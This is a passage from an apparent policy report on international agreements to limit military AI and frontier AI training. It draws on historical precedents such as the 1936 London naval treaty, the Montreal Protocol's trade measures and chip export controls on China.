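| Software starts a large cyberattack without approval | Not covered | Breach | Probably a breach |
| Drones choose their own targets in a raid that a general ordered | Not covered | Probably a breach | No breach |
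| A ship's guns fire automatically at an incoming missile | Not covered | Breach, if read literally | No breach |

The wider version of Bessent's agreement, read literally, would outlaw automatic defences that navies have used for decades, so neither government can have meant it. The narrower version forbids very little that anyone wants to do. It would let a general launch a thousand autonomous drones without any human seeing the targets, because the general was involved in the decision.

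None of the statements covers what may be the most realistic nuclear danger involving AI, which is that a human gives the order based on a machine's mistake. The president in the table fully controls the decision and has a few minutes to make it.

A breach would be hard to detect under every version, because the accused state holds the records of who or what approved an attack. The same problem arises when other states suspect a drone of choosing its own target. Even a government that had kept a human in charge could not easily prove it. Xi's wording is even harder to apply, because "human control" could mean that a person approves each strike, can stop the system, or wrote its instructions.

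A more useful promise would name something people could see or test. The two governments could say, for example, that two officers must approve every nuclear launch by a physical action that software cannot perform. Rivals still could not inspect the launch centre, but defectors and retired officers could recognise a violation.

### Powerful weapons without a substitute

A sceptic could conclude from this record that great powers give up only what they don't need. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) say they know of no clear case in which great powers held back from developing a potent military technology that had no ready substitute.

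In these cases, informal restraint held where states kept other means of doing what they had given up. When Bush and Gorbachev gave up nuclear artillery, they kept their long-range nuclear missiles, and the American army had guided conventional weapons that could do much of the same job. The United States gave up destructive anti-satellite tests but kept its interceptors and jammers. During the modern pause in nuclear testing, weapons designers have been able to rely on simulation and decades of old data. An earlier pause collapsed in 1961, when a Soviet designer with a new type of warhead had no way other than testing to find out whether it worked.

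Biological weapons are probably the best candidate for a counterexample. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, before any treaty required it. But he had nuclear weapons to deter the same enemies, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme despite joining the treaty that followed. The 1972 treaty on missile defences is another candidate, but interceptors worked badly then, and the United States withdrew in 2002, when it thought it could build better ones.

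The claim warrants some caution because it rests on a small number of cases and is difficult to disprove. A historian can find some substitute for almost any weapon in hindsight. When states abandon a technology early, nobody learns how powerful it would have been. Blinding lasers, for example, might have become important if armies had spent thirty years improving them.

The claim is also about development, not use. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though nothing really substitutes for one. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves find a strong precedent for international arrangements that combine efforts to stop a weapon from spreading with norms about how its owners may use it. States have handled nuclear weapons in roughly this way.

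Whether a substitute for AI exists depends on the activity. A government that keeps machines out of the launch decision can leave it to the leader who makes it today. Human staff can do most of what an AI adviser does, but more slowly. Remotely piloted drones can replace many autonomous ones. Some now trail a fibre-optic cable that an enemy cannot jam, although the cable limits their range and each drone still needs a pilot. A highly capable general-purpose model has no substitute, except possibly a large number of less capable ones. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, a mutual limit on training would be unprecedented.

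### What the lasting cases have in common

Lamberth and Scharre think restraint works best when the weapon has little military value, the rule is simple, states can verify compliance, and few states have to agree. The record supports some of these conditions more than others.

| Case | Value of what states gave up | Could rivals see a breach? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | High by the end | Yes, except small underground tests | Under three years |
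| Nuclear tests since the early 1990s | Fairly low | Yes, except very small tests | More than 30 years |
| Short-range nuclear weapons | Low | Hardly | 35 years, with exceptions |
| Commercial hacking | High for China | Sometimes, months later | About three years |
| Anti-satellite tests | Low | Within hours | At least three years |
| Warheads after New START | Moderate | Launchers yes, warheads no | Six months at most |

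In every case that lasted, the activity given up had low value to the rivals, but compliance was not always easy to monitor. Hardly anyone could check the 1991 withdrawals, yet they are among the most durable cases. The 1958–61 testing pause was much easier to monitor, and it still broke, because monitoring could reveal Soviet tests to Washington but could not reduce their value to Moscow. There are only six cases, and their ratings partly reflect hindsight, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

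The number of states matters mainly when one of them is left out. In two cases, a state that had made no commitment helped undo the restraint of others. French tests gave Moscow an excuse to resume nuclear testing in 1961, and China's growing arsenal gave Washington a reason to refuse a two-way limit with Russia in 2026.

Of the four AI activities, human control over nuclear launch looks most like the cases of restraint that lasted. A government with submarines that can survive an attack gains little from machines that could launch without permission. The rule is also simple, and only nine states have to follow it. Rivals can't check whether the others comply, but that matters less than it would for a weapon they wanted.

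Training the most capable models looks more like nuclear testing in 1958. Only two countries would have to hold back at first, and each could see whether the other's large data centres were running, though not what they were being used for. But the value of training is high and rising. Researchers could also keep improving their algorithms during a pause, as weapons laboratories improved their designs between 1958 and 1961. Whichever side had prepared better could then start a much larger training run at short notice, and the other might need months to catch up. To make a pause last, the two governments would have to watch for preparations as well as training.

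Autonomous weapons have almost nothing in common with the cases where informal restraint has lasted. They are valuable, dozens of states can build them, and the behavior a promise would forbid happens inside software. AI that advises commanders has the same problems.

Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states find it easier to give up weapons on which their armed forces do not yet rely. In Ukraine, armed forces are coming to rely on autonomous drones, so the chance to give those up easily is passing. Timing may still help with nuclear launch decisions. No nuclear power is known to rely on modern AI to order a launch, so for now a government can promise not to use it that way without dismantling anything.

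## Treaty clauses written for the outsider

The United States and Russia let their warhead limits lapse in 2026 partly because they worried about countries that had never accepted such limits. Treaty drafters can protect members against outsiders by delaying members' obligations until enough states have joined, or by letting members loosen a limit or leave when an outsider becomes dangerous. They can also let the outsider take part in a limited way, such as by giving it a seat without a vote, or trade in return for following some of the rules.

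### Waiting for enough members

Most treaties specify how many countries must ratify before the terms bind anyone. The Mine Ban Treaty needed ratification by any 40 countries, so no great power could delay it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors when negotiators drew up the list. Thirty years after opening for signature, it still lacks ratification from nine of the 44, including the United States and Russia, so it is not in force. Naming the important states assures each member that it will not have to restrain itself alone, but it also gives every named state a veto.

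A condition based on shares can have the same effect without naming anyone. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by industrialised countries that had produced 55% of the group's carbon dioxide in 1990. After the United States, with about 36%, declined to join, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which had about 17%. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

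American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, so the United States would have a veto over a treaty on AI training that could take effect only after countries whose companies own even half of that capacity had joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons could follow the mine ban treaty and take effect after any 40 states had ratified it.

### The London treaty of 1936

An escalator clause lets members exceed a limit when an outsider exceeds it. The best-known example comes from the naval treaties between the world wars. The Washington treaty of 1922 let any party end the limits for everyone by giving two years' notice, which Japan did in December 1934. In January 1936, Japan also walked out of the London conference on a replacement treaty. According to American testimony to the Senate, reprinted by ibiblio, the other powers had refused to discuss a "common upper limit", which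 would have entitled Japan to a fleet as large as theirs.

The United States, Britain, France, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India signed a naval treaty without Japan on 25 March 1936. It limited the size of each battleship and its guns, but not how many battleships a country could have. The treaty's text, reprinted in the New Zealand General Assembly's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936), dealt with Japan's absence in two ways.

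Battleships could carry guns of up to 14 inches in calibre, but if any party to the Washington treaty had not agreed to this by 1 April 1937 at the latest, the limit would rise automatically to 16 inches, without anyone having to prove what Japan was building.

The escalator clause, Article 25, was more open-ended. If a non-party authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits, each member could depart from them as far as it thought its security required. It first had to tell the others what it planned and why. The members would then consult to try to keep the departures small, and after three months each was free to act. The treaty had no ordinary withdrawal clause and was to run until the end of 1942, so Article 25 was the main way for a member to escape the limits in peacetime.

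| Date | Event | Tonnage limit | Gun limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March 1936 | Members sign | 35,000 | 14 inches |
| 1 April 1937 | Deadline passes without Japan's agreement | 35,000 | 16 inches |
| 29 July 1937 | Treaty enters into force | 35,000 | 16 inches |
| 30 June 1938 | Members agree to a higher limit | 45,000 | 16 inches |

### How the limits rose

According to Hull in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, the main naval powers other than Japan, including Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union, had accepted a 14-inch limit on guns by January 1937, with an exception for two Soviet ships. Japan objected to limits on the type of ship without limits on numbers, and formally refused on 27 March.

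The American navy had prepared for this. U.S. Naval Institute's *United States* (1937) records that it had designed two new battleships so that turrets with three 16-inch guns could replace turrets with four 14-inch ones, and that officers were already telling reporters about the switch in March. Britain kept 14-inch guns on the battleships it had begun. Wanganui Chronicle's *Naval Gun Limitation* (1937) gives the official explanation, that the new British gun was good enough. But Britain also had to order its guns in 1936 to have the ships ready by about 1940, so it could not wait for Japan's answer. A late adjustment favours members that can change their plans quickly.

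The tonnage limit caused more trouble because the members needed evidence. 19FortyFive's *The Yamato-Class Has a Message for Today’s Navy (And It Isn’t Pretty)* recounts that Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, with 18.1-inch guns, in November 1937. By the treaty's measure it would displace more than 60,000 tons. In February 1938 the three main members asked Japan about reports of 46,000-ton battleships, and Japan declined to give any information.

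Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, privately admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship above the limits. Japan completed the first of its 18.1-inch guns that month.

American officials disagreed about what to do. According to *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)*, the navy wanted to act alone and invoke Article 25 for all types of ship. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in London, wanted to act with Britain, and only for ships the United States was going to build. He also preferred Article 26, which covered any change of circumstances and so needed no proof about Japan. But Article 26 only allowed members to change their building plans for the current year, within the existing size limits.

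The members chose to invoke Article 25 even though they lacked proof. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull proposed to say that Japan's silence left them "no alternative" but to accept the reports. The United States gave formal notice at the end of March.

Washington had told its allies that it wanted no upper limit, but on 30 June, as the three months ran out, it signed a protocol with Britain and France that set one at 45,000 tons. The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that Britain had wanted a lower figure and would keep to 40,000 tons for the time being, according to Hansard (1938). Britain signed similar protocols with Germany and the Soviet Union, which had accepted the same kinds of limit in separate agreements with London.

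### Did the clause save the treaty?

The treaty did little to limit American battleships after June 1938. The next class that the United States designed was planned at 45,000 tons, which the new limit allowed. The clause did not restrain Japan either. According to a news agency report in Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, Japanese naval circles said that American escalation would compel Japan to build bigger ships. By then, the *Yamato* had been under construction for more than four months.

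The clause kept the members together. Without it, the United States would have had to choose between smaller ships than Japan's and breaking the treaty. Instead it accepted an upper limit it had not wanted, kept the 16-inch limit on guns, and went on exchanging building plans with Britain and France. Italy even joined in December 1938, as UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) shows. It may have joined more because of the looser limit than because of the treaty's appeal, since its new battleships were well above 35,000 tons. War broke out nine months later, so nobody knows how long the arrangement would have lasted.

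Hall (1982), an Oxford thesis on the naval treaties, dates the end of naval limitation to 1936, when the limits on fleet size expired. On that view, the clause had little left to save. That seems a little harsh, because the treaty still limited the size of individual ships, which drove much of the cost. But by 1938 it was mainly an agreement to share information and avoid surprises among states that did not expect to fight each other.

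The members also based the new limit on an underestimate of Japan's new battleships. In January 1938 most foreign naval attachés in Tokyo put the ships at 45,000 or 46,000 tons, according to the naval history site NavWeaps. Japan disguised the 18.1-inch guns by calling them a "special type" of 16-inch gun, and in August 1944 American naval intelligence still listed the *Yamato* at 40,000 tons. The underestimate did limit the escalation, though, because if the members had known the ships' true size, they would probably have set a much higher limit or none.

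### Partial places for outsiders

The separate agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union gave two non-parties a place beside the London treaty. More recent arrangements vary in how much they ask of the outsider:

| Outsider | What it gave | What it got | What members got |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, on missile exports since 1992 | Pledges to follow the exporters' guidelines; published export controls from 2002 | Relief from American sanctions | Fewer Chinese sales of complete missiles |
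| India, on nuclear trade since 2008 | Inspections at 14 of its 22 power reactors; a promise to continue its pause in nuclear testing | Foreign uranium and reactors, while keeping its weapons | More inspections; a large new market |
| United States, at mine-ban meetings since 2009 | A share of the meetings' costs; explanations of its policy | A voice, with no vote and no obligations | Regular contact with the largest donor to mine clearance |

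China's pledges concern the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of 35 countries that coordinate limits on missile exports. The strictest limits apply to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. In 1991 the United States imposed sanctions over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan, then lifted the sanctions after China promised to follow the group's guidelines. The United States imposed new sanctions over further shipments in 1993 and lifted those after China made a more specific promise in 1994. In 2000 China made a third, broader promise, and the United States waived penalties for past sales.

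China therefore received something each time it promised to stop a similar kind of trade. Its sales of complete missiles largely ended, but the United States was still penalising Chinese companies in 2023 and 2024 for supplying Pakistan's missile programme. The arrangement did not make staying out more attractive than joining, since China applied for membership in 2004. The members, who decide by consensus, did not admit it.

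India's exemption is the clearest case of a reward for staying out. Supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. From 1992 they generally sold reactors and fuel only to the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises and to countries that accepted inspections at all their nuclear sites. India never joined that treaty. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from the inspection rule in return for a promise to separate its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspection. India did this in stages up to 2014. Importing fuel for its civilian reactors left India with more of its own uranium to use in weapons if it chose.

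Pakistan asked for the same exemption as India and did not get it, but China later sold it more reactors anyway. The argument for exempting India was that it had refused to sign the treaty for four decades, and there was little sign that refusing to trade with it for longer would change its mind. The suppliers gained inspections they would not otherwise have had, but they also showed that a large enough country can wait for the rules to change.

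Observer status is the easiest concession for members to make, and it secures the least from the outsider. The United States attended a 2014 mine-ban conference in Maputo as an observer, and the Obama administration used the occasion to promise to stop making and buying mines. The conference gave Washington a deadline and an audience, but it did not make the promise last. Staying out brought little reward, since the treaty requires observers to share the cost of the meetings they attend.

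### Changing the threshold in an AI agreement

The most detailed clauses for AI are in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Several openly available models had already exceeded the upper threshold when the draft appeared.

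A fixed threshold would become weaker over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years to exclude models of the same ability. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which should slow this decline.

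The head of the agreement's technical body could change the thresholds at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. At first, the council would consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, so either could block approval of a tighter limit it disliked and wait for it to expire. At the usual rate of progress, the computation needed falls by only about 9% in 30 days, so the emergency power is mainly useful against a sudden breakthrough.

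*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-member council that can instead confirm a new threshold by a majority of those voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough, even against the United States and China. Deadlock is less likely under this rule, but a great power that loses a vote is more likely to leave.

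Neither draft has an escalator clause, which would let members match an outsider's buildup, because both are based on the premise that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who builds it. Matching a rival's battleships makes a navy safer, but on that premise members gain nothing by building superintelligence too. Both drafts instead rely on denying outsiders the technology and, as a last resort, on force. An escalator clause makes more sense to a government that mainly fears falling behind, and Washington and Beijing today are closer to that position than to the drafts' premise.

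### How hard it should be to leave

Under the 2025 draft, a party can withdraw with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Before it leaves, it must hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Few governments would withdraw on those terms. A great power that wanted to resume training would be more likely to break the agreement, giving the other parties no notice.

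Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes making an agreement easier to leave, with an outsider in mind. In Finke's scenario, China and the NATO countries have agreed to cap training compute, and a country outside the agreement, once far behind, obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest anyone has built a data centre for the most capable models is about four months. Finke therefore recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, so that members can leave in time to stay ahead.

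If an outsider took four months to build a site, members who had to give 12 months' notice to withdraw would still be bound eight months after it was finished, even if they spotted it on the first day. With four months' notice, they could leave as the site opened, or two months later if they took two months to notice it. The shorter period depends on good monitoring, and Finke acknowledges that construction could also get faster.

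Finke's agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A fixed term makes it easier for a hesitant government to join, but companies could spend the last year preparing to train much larger models as soon as the cap expired.

If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That is an odd example, because the Washington treaty had an exit clause and Japan used it. (Finke dates Japan's notice to the end of a 24-year period, but it came less than 13 years after the signing.)

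### Too easy or too hard to trigger

A member whose only option is withdrawal must either keep all of its obligations or give them all up. An escalator clause lets it loosen one limit and stay in the treaty, but the drafters have to decide how much evidence about the outsider it needs before doing so.

Suppose members may raise a cap on training when they have a credible report that an outsider has exceeded it, and each year there is a 10% chance of a credible but false report. Over five years, the chance of at least one needless increase is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Each increase would give the outsider a reason to speed up, and the race would resume because of a false report.

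If the clause requires proof instead, the yearly chance of a false trigger might fall to 1%, or about 5% over five years. But the members might then prove only four in ten real breaches. In the other six cases, they would have to accept falling behind, leave, or pretend to have proof. The United States came close to pretending in 1938. The choice is harder with AI than with battleships, because other states can see a large data centre but not what is being trained there.

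The 1936 treaty suggests some ways to reduce the problem. It included a fallback limit on gun size, so when Japan refused, the limit rose to 16 inches instead of lapsing. An AI agreement could also set a fallback cap in advance. It could treat an outsider's refusal to answer questions about a suspicious site as grounds for escalation, as the members did in 1938. The trigger could instead be something visible, such as a completed data centre above a certain size, though ordinary commercial sites would also set it off. A waiting period would give members time to negotiate a smaller increase, as Britain and France did with the United States.

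Escalation is harder to reverse with AI than with warships. Navies can scrap a battleship if the outsider later agrees to limits, and they scrapped dozens under the Washington treaty. Members can delete a more capable model, but they cannot be sure that nobody has kept a copy, and their researchers will remember how they made it.

For autonomous weapons, an escalator clause would probably be a right to respond in kind. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but many states joined on the condition that they could use them against anyone who used them first. A ban on autonomous weapons that included the same condition might attract the five countries that left the mine ban because of Russia. To be ready to respond, they would have to develop and stockpile the weapons, so the treaty would forbid only first use. They would also struggle to prove that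 Russia had used autonomous weapons first, because they would have to show that software, not a soldier, had chosen the target.

### Partial places in an AI regime

An autonomous-weapons treaty could easily offer the United States, Russia and China observer seats and invite them to accept individual rules, such as a promise not to export weapons that nobody can switch off. China's missile pledges suggest that such a promise can reduce sales of complete weapons while companies go on selling parts. The parts of autonomous drones are mostly ordinary electronics and software, so a pledge that covered only finished weapons would achieve less.

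In an agreement on training AI models, Scher and colleagues propose partial participation only for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by it and accepts inspections. They suggest it could treat an AI agreement the same way. This would not reward a holdout, because Taiwan is outside such treaties for lack of diplomatic recognition.

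India's exemption would be a more tempting model for a great power. An outsider could open its commercial data centres to inspection, keep its military ones closed, and buy foreign chips for the commercial sites. As with uranium, every imported chip in a commercial data centre would free a domestic one for military use. Members could limit the damage by making the exemption temporary, which India's was not. An outsider that stopped admitting inspectors would keep the chips it had bought, but it would soon need new ones because AI chips become outdated within a few years.

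## Denying technology, restricting trade and threatening force

Because an outsider has to keep replacing its AI chips, the states that supply them can put pressure on it by refusing to sell it more. This is a form of denial, which means withholding the goods, services or expertise that an outsider needs for a restricted activity. Trade measures go further by reducing the outsider's own sales, for example by banning AI services developed there. Sanctions can reach business unrelated to AI, such as banking or oil. A further step is to threaten to disable or destroy the outsider's AI project.

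Each step puts more pressure on a country to join the regime. The point at which pressure becomes compulsion depends on the country as well as the measure. A chip embargo could end large-scale AI training in a country that makes no chips, whereas China has responded to one by making more of its own.

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. A threat that breaks this rule voids a state's consent to a treaty, but economic pressure does not. When governments negotiated the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a group of developing countries wanted economic pressure to void consent too, but they got only a separate declaration condemning it.

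### Why the Montreal Protocol's trade limits worked

The Montreal Protocol is the usual model for economic pressure on states outside a treaty. Its *Article 4* (UN Environment Programme) required members to ban imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. Members later agreed to stop importing refrigerators, air conditioners and other products that contained the chemicals. But they could exempt a non-party that kept to the limits and reported its data, so a state could avoid the bans without joining.

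Threats to cut trade often fail because they also hurt the side that makes them. Barrett explains that this one was credible because members had their own reasons to enforce it. If they cut production and non-parties did not, factories could move to the non-parties and sell their products back to members. A trade ban would prevent this. By Barrett's account, members never had to enforce the ban because the threat was enough.

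South Korea is probably the most important country that the threat helped bring in. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), South Korean production of the chemicals rose from 36% of the country's consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and the country could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and electronics factories used the chemicals as solvents. Members had said they might also ban goods made with the chemicals, even if the goods contained none. South Korea joined in 1992. A year later, experts advised that such a ban would cost far more to enforce than it was worth, and members dropped the idea.

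Trade threats did not bring in the largest developing countries, China and India. Both held out for money, and members created a fund of $160 million for 1991–93, with another $80 million to cover the two. Once China and India had joined, non-parties had much smaller markets left to trade with, so staying out cost the remaining non-parties more.

Suppose, for example, that joining costs a country 10, and that losing all its foreign trade in the affected goods would cost it 25. It will join once members account for more than 40% of that trade. If members pay part of the cost of joining, reducing it to 4, the threshold falls to 16%.

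Some of the same reasoning applies to a ban on outsiders' AI services. If members limited their own training, their companies might lose customers to more capable foreign models, so those companies would want a ban. But a downloaded model is harder to stop at a border than a refrigerator, and a product designed with a forbidden model may carry no trace of it, much like the electronics. The ozone treaty also had help from industry. DuPont, a major American producer, said in 1986 that it could have alternatives on the market in volume within five years. No company offers a safe substitute for the most capable AI models.

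### Denying chips to China

In October 2022 the United States barred companies from selling China the most capable AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The Netherlands and Japan added controls on equipment in 2023. Their help mattered because the supply chain depends on a few companies in a few countries. As MIRI points out, American companies design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the processors. Three Korean and American companies dominate the special memory these chips use, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.

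China has much less computing power than the United States, partly because of these controls and partly because American companies spend far more on data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. Smuggling has narrowed the gap. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up a third of China's total, which would mean that smuggling has raised that total by half.

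The controls have also helped Chinese chipmakers win customers at home. Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from roughly 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, when Chinese makers held 41% (Mills 2026, *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*). Beijing had subsidised its chip industry since 2014, so some of this shift would probably have happened without the controls. In December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. Answering users' requests demands less of chips than training a leading model does, but using Huawei chips for this work frees the Nvidia chips they replace for training.

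Enforcement has caught only a small part of the smuggling. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in a case about 130 servers (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026). At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 1,000 chips, while Epoch AI's lowest estimate for all smuggling is the equivalent of 290,000. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes prosecutions involving legitimate-looking companies, relabelled goods and transit points in South-East Asia. The agency that polices this trade has little money for the job, according to Dennis's *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (2026).

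Sellers and buyers have little reason to help enforce chip export controls. According to Dent's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (2026), US officials reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's own checks for smuggling. Inside China the trade is legal, and the hardware reviewers GamersNexus met middlemen who openly connect buyers with suppliers (*The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market*, 2025). The US Commerce Department has now said it will require licences to ship advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for some American companies.

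The US government has also wavered over which chips to deny China. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 there in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was more powerful than any chip Nvidia could sell in China at the time. Mills reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a company whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's blacklist.

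Denying China technology has slowed it without bringing it closer to accepting limits on AI. Denial was very unlikely to bring China closer because Washington has never publicly offered to lift the controls if Beijing accepts a rule, as members of the ozone treaty did for non-parties that complied. The controls may also damage older regimes. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that using export controls unilaterally and coercively jeopardises the groups of states that jointly restrict trade in weapons technology.

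### An agreement led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft agreement assumes that Washington and Beijing have agreed to stop the race to superintelligence, and provides for denying technology to anyone who continues and using force against them. Under the terms Scher and colleagues propose, a request to sell AI chips to a non-party would normally be denied. Members could buy chips from each other fairly freely, but sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need American and Chinese approval. Without that control, a country could join, build a chip factory, then leave and keep making chips for years.

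At first, outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would monitor its use. If that proved too risky, members could ban outsiders from renting chips, or even from using AI models.

Members would also have to stop their citizens and companies from funding, teaching or otherwise assisting forbidden research anywhere. Under MIRI's proposal, researchers who moved abroad to continue such work would risk arrest, and former AI developers would be offered paid positions in safer fields. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

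If denial failed, members would turn to sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans, and as a last resort to force. Any member could attack a project without permission if it had credible evidence that the project aimed at superintelligence. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the executive council would review the attack. But the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself.

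The draft also makes it easy to fall under suspicion, because it treats any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the draft's upper limit.

Scher and colleagues base the use of force on the right of self-defence. The UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments reject extending it to a threat that may be years away. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously. Members of an AI arms-control regime could promise one another not to treat such attacks as aggression, but the promise would not bind a state outside the regime.

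If the two leading AI powers and their allies joined the regime, few countries outside it could buy or make the chips they needed. A nuclear-armed outsider such as Russia would still be hard to threaten with force. *The Closing Window* (2026) says leaders might not commit to military action, which would weaken deterrence, but adds that leaders worried enough to halt their own AI development would probably follow through. Following through is plausible against a small country, but less so against one with thousands of warheads.

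MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how states can respond to dangerous programmes, but both are discouraging. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Sanctions and sabotage slowed Iran's programme, but Israel and the United States still bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

### An agreement aimed at the United States and China

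Another proposal from 2025 does not assume that either superpower will cooperate. It is meant for middle powers, countries that can neither win an AI race nor stop one alone. Its drafters fear that these countries will otherwise have to ally with a superpower and hope it respects their sovereignty after it wins.

Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. They would agree in advance on a series of red lines for AI research, each with its own penalty. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. All members would impose them at once, so that a superpower could not direct its retaliation at whichever country acted first. In extreme cases members would claim a right of self-defence, arguing that the most dangerous research amounts to an imminent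 armed attack.

The agreement would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its people. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce about 30% of world output but have about 9% of the population, so they would need India or several other large developing countries to join.

| | Agreement led by the superpowers | Agreement among middle powers |
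|---|---|---|
| First members | The United States and China | Enough countries to reach both 20% thresholds |
| Main targets | Any other country that tries to catch up | The United States and China, until they join |
| Main leverage | Control of most AI chips and the best models | Access to markets and to parts of the chip supply chain |
| Main weakness | Two rivals must agree first | Members depend on their targets for trade and often for defence |

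The drafters hope that pressure to join would grow with membership, as it did under the Montreal Protocol. Each superpower could also badly hurt the other by joining first, so the two might compete to join instead of racing to develop AI.

A critic of the proposal objected that the United States could pressure members one at a time and make early defection attractive. Events in 2025 support the objection. After President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world that April, the United Kingdom, Japan, the European Union and South Korea each negotiated separately with Washington and settled on different terms.

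One of the drafters called this a good point that they had not had time to address in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. But the drafter relied mainly on members' conviction, arguing that a government that expects superintelligence to end its independence, even in the best case, would be hard to bribe or frighten. That may be true, but then the coalition can hold only if its governments already share a belief that few of them have expressed. Heavy penalties could also discourage hesitant countries from joining.

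The same critic doubted that economic pressure would work on leaders who expected superintelligence within two to five years. In the earlier tipping example, a country lost at most 25 from isolation. If its leaders thought winning the race was worth 100, they would accept complete isolation. The drafters largely agree, and expect economic measures mainly to slow the superpowers while middle powers prepare military deterrence. They therefore want to start early, before either superpower thinks it is close to winning.

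### What members could deny the United States

The most obvious things to withhold from the United States are the parts of the chip supply chain that American companies do not control. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all joined, they could withhold chipmaking machines, processors and most of the advanced memory. This would slow the growth of American computing power within months. But the United States would keep the chips it already has, and TSMC's factory in Arizona and the memory plants of Micron, an American company, could keep running for a while.

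The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea probably have the most leverage over American AI, but they could lose a lot by using it. A factory in California makes the light source for ASML's most advanced machines, so Washington could stop their production. Taiwan relies on American weapons and possible American help against a Chinese invasion, and South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops, so both would be risking their survival.

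Europe could threaten to withhold other goods. According to Institut Delors' *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026), the United States gets more than 80% of its imports from the EU in 67 product categories, while China depends on the EU to the same extent in 41. Together, the two lists include insulin, medical technology and specialised machinery. Some of these would be hard to replace quickly, but withholding insulin would punish patients for decisions made by AI companies and the White House. That would be very hard to defend in public, so it would be hard to make the threat credible.

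China has shown that withholding exports can change American policy. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Within three weeks Trump and Xi had agreed a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. China had a near-monopoly, could act alone and did not need American protection. A coalition of American allies would have to act together while relying on American protection, and it might also lack a near-monopoly.

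If a major power stays outside limits on autonomous weapons, its allies could withhold bases, data and overflight rights instead of goods. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory. The United States had to give up its planned northern front but still invaded.

### Threatening to stop a rival's project

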